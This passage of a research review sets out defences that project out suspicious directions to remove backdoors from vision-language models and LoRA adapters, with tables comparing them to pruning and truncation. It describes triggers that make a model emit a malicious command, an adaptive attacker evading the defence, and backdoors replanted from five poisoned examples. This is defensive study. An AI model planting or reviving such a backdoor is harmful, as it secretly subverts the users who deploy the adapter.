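Clean performance mostly held steady or improved. The largest drop in the table was almost nine points, on questions after the VLOOD attack. Pruning was much less reliable. On the same captioning task, Fine-Pruning left attack success rates between 0.6% and 87%, even though it used 1,000 clean samples and retrained the connector.

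The projection removed three to seven of the ten directions in the captioning tests, although the first comparison had shown only one outlier. Some of these directions may have had little to do with the backdoor. But the choice of directions did matter, because removing the same number at random left average attack success rates between 37% and 71%. Keeping only the suspicious directions produced a weak backdoor at best, so the backdoor also depends on directions that the projection leaves in place.

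The method was most sensitive to the number of directions compared. Several attacks still worked well when it compared three directions, but none did when it compared ten or more. The defence was effective at any threshold from 30° to 70°, and with a clean sample of only eight. It caused no harm in tests on models without a backdoor, where one caption score rose from 125 to 133.

An attacker who knows about the defence can penalise any part of the update that lies outside the pseudo-benign subspace, which makes the angles smaller. Yang and colleagues tried this with the BadNet attack and lowered the threshold to 20° in response. The projection then removed the backdoor at every penalty strength, and a strong enough penalty prevented the attacker from planting it at all. A defender would have to choose the lower threshold without knowing that he faces this attacker, so Yang and colleagues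 advise using the lowest one that preserves clean performance.

### One direction in a low-rank adapter

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) customises a language model by freezing its weights and adding an update BA, the product of two thin matrices, to many of its weight matrices. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) studied backdoors in adapters of rank 8, where B has eight columns and A has eight rows. One such adapter made the model answer with a malicious computer command when an instruction ended in a certain phrase.

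To estimate the backdoor's direction, they took 12 clean instructions and added six different endings to each. For each of the 72 pairs, they computed how much the ending changed the adapter's output, averaged over the words. SVD of the centred differences gives a top direction u, and the defence replaces B with

B′ = (I − uuᵀ)B

This removes a direction from the update's output, whereas Yang and colleagues remove directions from its input. Each weight matrix needs its own direction, u. When Fu and Gao used one shared direction for all matrices with the same output size, the attack success rate fell only from 60% to 24%.

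Polite endings without the trigger, such as "thank you", also worked, because every difference passes through B, which stretches some directions much more than others. As a result, u tends to lie close to the direction that B stretches most, whatever the ending. The method therefore removes the adapter's strongest direction without identifying a backdoor.

On a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, projecting out one direction reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 0% on 1,000 new prompts. It also stopped the attack on five of six other configurations, but failed on Spark-X2.6-4B, where the original trigger still worked every time. The backdoor in that model was spread over all eight channels between A and B, and Fu and Gao had to scale all of B down to 30% to stop it. On the small Qwen model, a trigger based on sentence structure instead of a phrase also survived, with an attack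 success rate of 54%. Removing six directions from both A and B reduced that rate to 0%.

They compared the projection with pruning, which silences k of the eight channels, and with truncation, which removes the k largest singular components. They tried every k from 1 to 8. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts a set of reference answers, so lower is better.

| Method | Attack success at k = 1 | Smallest k that stopped the attack | Weight change at that k | Perplexity at that k |
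|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 49.2% | 4 | 29.2% | 26.5 |
| Pruning in the style of ANP | 28.7% | 2 | 13.5% | 26.9 |
| Truncation | 0.0% | 1 | 35.6% | 31.2 |
| Projection | 0.0% | 1 | 19.0% | 23.3 |
| Removing the adapter | – | 8 | 100% | 24.6 |

ANP-style pruning changed the weights least, but a defender couldn't find out that k = 2 is enough without having the trigger. The projection worked at k = 1 without any search. By this measure, though, the projection was only slightly better than removing the adapter, and the other methods were worse than removing it.

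Fu and Gao warn that measuring perplexity cannot replace testing the task itself. The cleaned model answered 38.3% of 300 multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 38.7% for the public model. This shows that the projection did not damage general ability, but it does not show that the adapter kept what it had learned. On an adapter trained to give answers in a fixed format, the projection reduced the share of correctly formatted answers from 100% to 86%.

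The damage was clearer on an adapter with no backdoor, which had taught the model to reply briefly. After projection, the average reply grew from 56 to 119 characters, most of the way back to the public model's 141. They therefore recommend checking an adapter for suspicious behaviour before projecting it. Projection did not harm clean models in Yang and colleagues' tests, possibly because it removed only directions that a clean update lacked.

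### When fine-tuning restores the backdoor

An attack success rate of zero shows only that the trigger does not currently work. To find out how much of the backdoor remained, Fu and Gao merged each cleaned adapter into the model, attached a new one and trained it on five poisoned examples. After each epoch (one pass through the examples), they tested the trigger on 12 prompts. A low training loss in the first epoch means the model learned the poisoned examples easily.

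| Starting point | Attack success after one epoch | After two epochs | Loss in the first epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection, one direction of B | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Projection, six directions of A and B | 0% | 100% | 1.98 |
| The same, plus directions from a clean adapter | 0% | 25% | 2.65 |
| Public model, never poisoned | 0% | 100% | 2.27 |
| Clean adapter, trained on 1,000 examples | 0% | 42% | 3.02 |

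After three epochs, the attack worked every time from all five starting points. Pruned and truncated adapters behaved much like the one-direction projection, with attack success rates of 92% to 100% after one epoch.

Two epochs of training on poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in the public model, which had never contained one. Only the cleaned model's result after the first epoch is therefore evidence that projection left part of the old backdoor behind. An attacker who can train the cleaned model on poisoned examples hardly needs those remains, because a second epoch would give him a new backdoor. The experiment is more useful for measuring what projection leaves behind than for warning about a new attack. It gives no reason to think that fine-tuning on clean data would restore the backdoor.

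The attack's success depended on how much of the trigger's effect on the adapter's output survived. Fu and Gao removed one direction at a time from both A and B. With 58% of the effect left, the attack success rate after one epoch was 100%. It was 75% with 28% left, 42% with 23%, and zero with 12%. The size of the update did not explain this. Adding random noise that more than doubled the poisoned update's size left the head start intact, while randomly rotating the update's directions, which preserves its size, eliminated it.

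Removing six directions shrinks B by about two thirds, so the adapter loses most of what the user downloaded it for. Even so, on InternLM2.5-1.8B, another language model, the attack returned after one epoch. The attack took longer to return with the variant that adds directions from a clean adapter, although with 50 prompts its success rate after two epochs was 43% rather than 25%. But the best version needs a clean adapter trained on 1,000 examples, and a user who already has one for the task could use it instead.

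Fu and Gao also retested three adapter defences from other groups. Two of them, LoRA-Patch and a projection by Li and Kim, stopped the attack at first, which independently supports the claim that projection can block a backdoor in an adapter. Both failed after one epoch of poisoned training, with attack success rates between 92% and 100%. The third, NEEDLE, let 27.5% of attacks succeed even before that training. It protects the main direction of clean behaviour, which overlapped heavily with the backdoor's direction in these small adapters.

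This retest supports Yang and colleagues' results only indirectly. Those results, like Fu and Gao's for their own projections, come from the group that designed the method. Fu and Gao list Yang and colleagues' vision-language method among those evaluated only for immediate attack success, but Yang and colleagues also tested reactivation by training cleaned models on 10 to 500 poisoned samples. Models cleaned by pruning regained a high attack success rate with 50 samples, while the rate rose much more slowly after projection. The test did not include a model that had never been poisoned, so it cannot show whether their projection removes all or only part of a previously backdoored model's advantage in relearning the attack.
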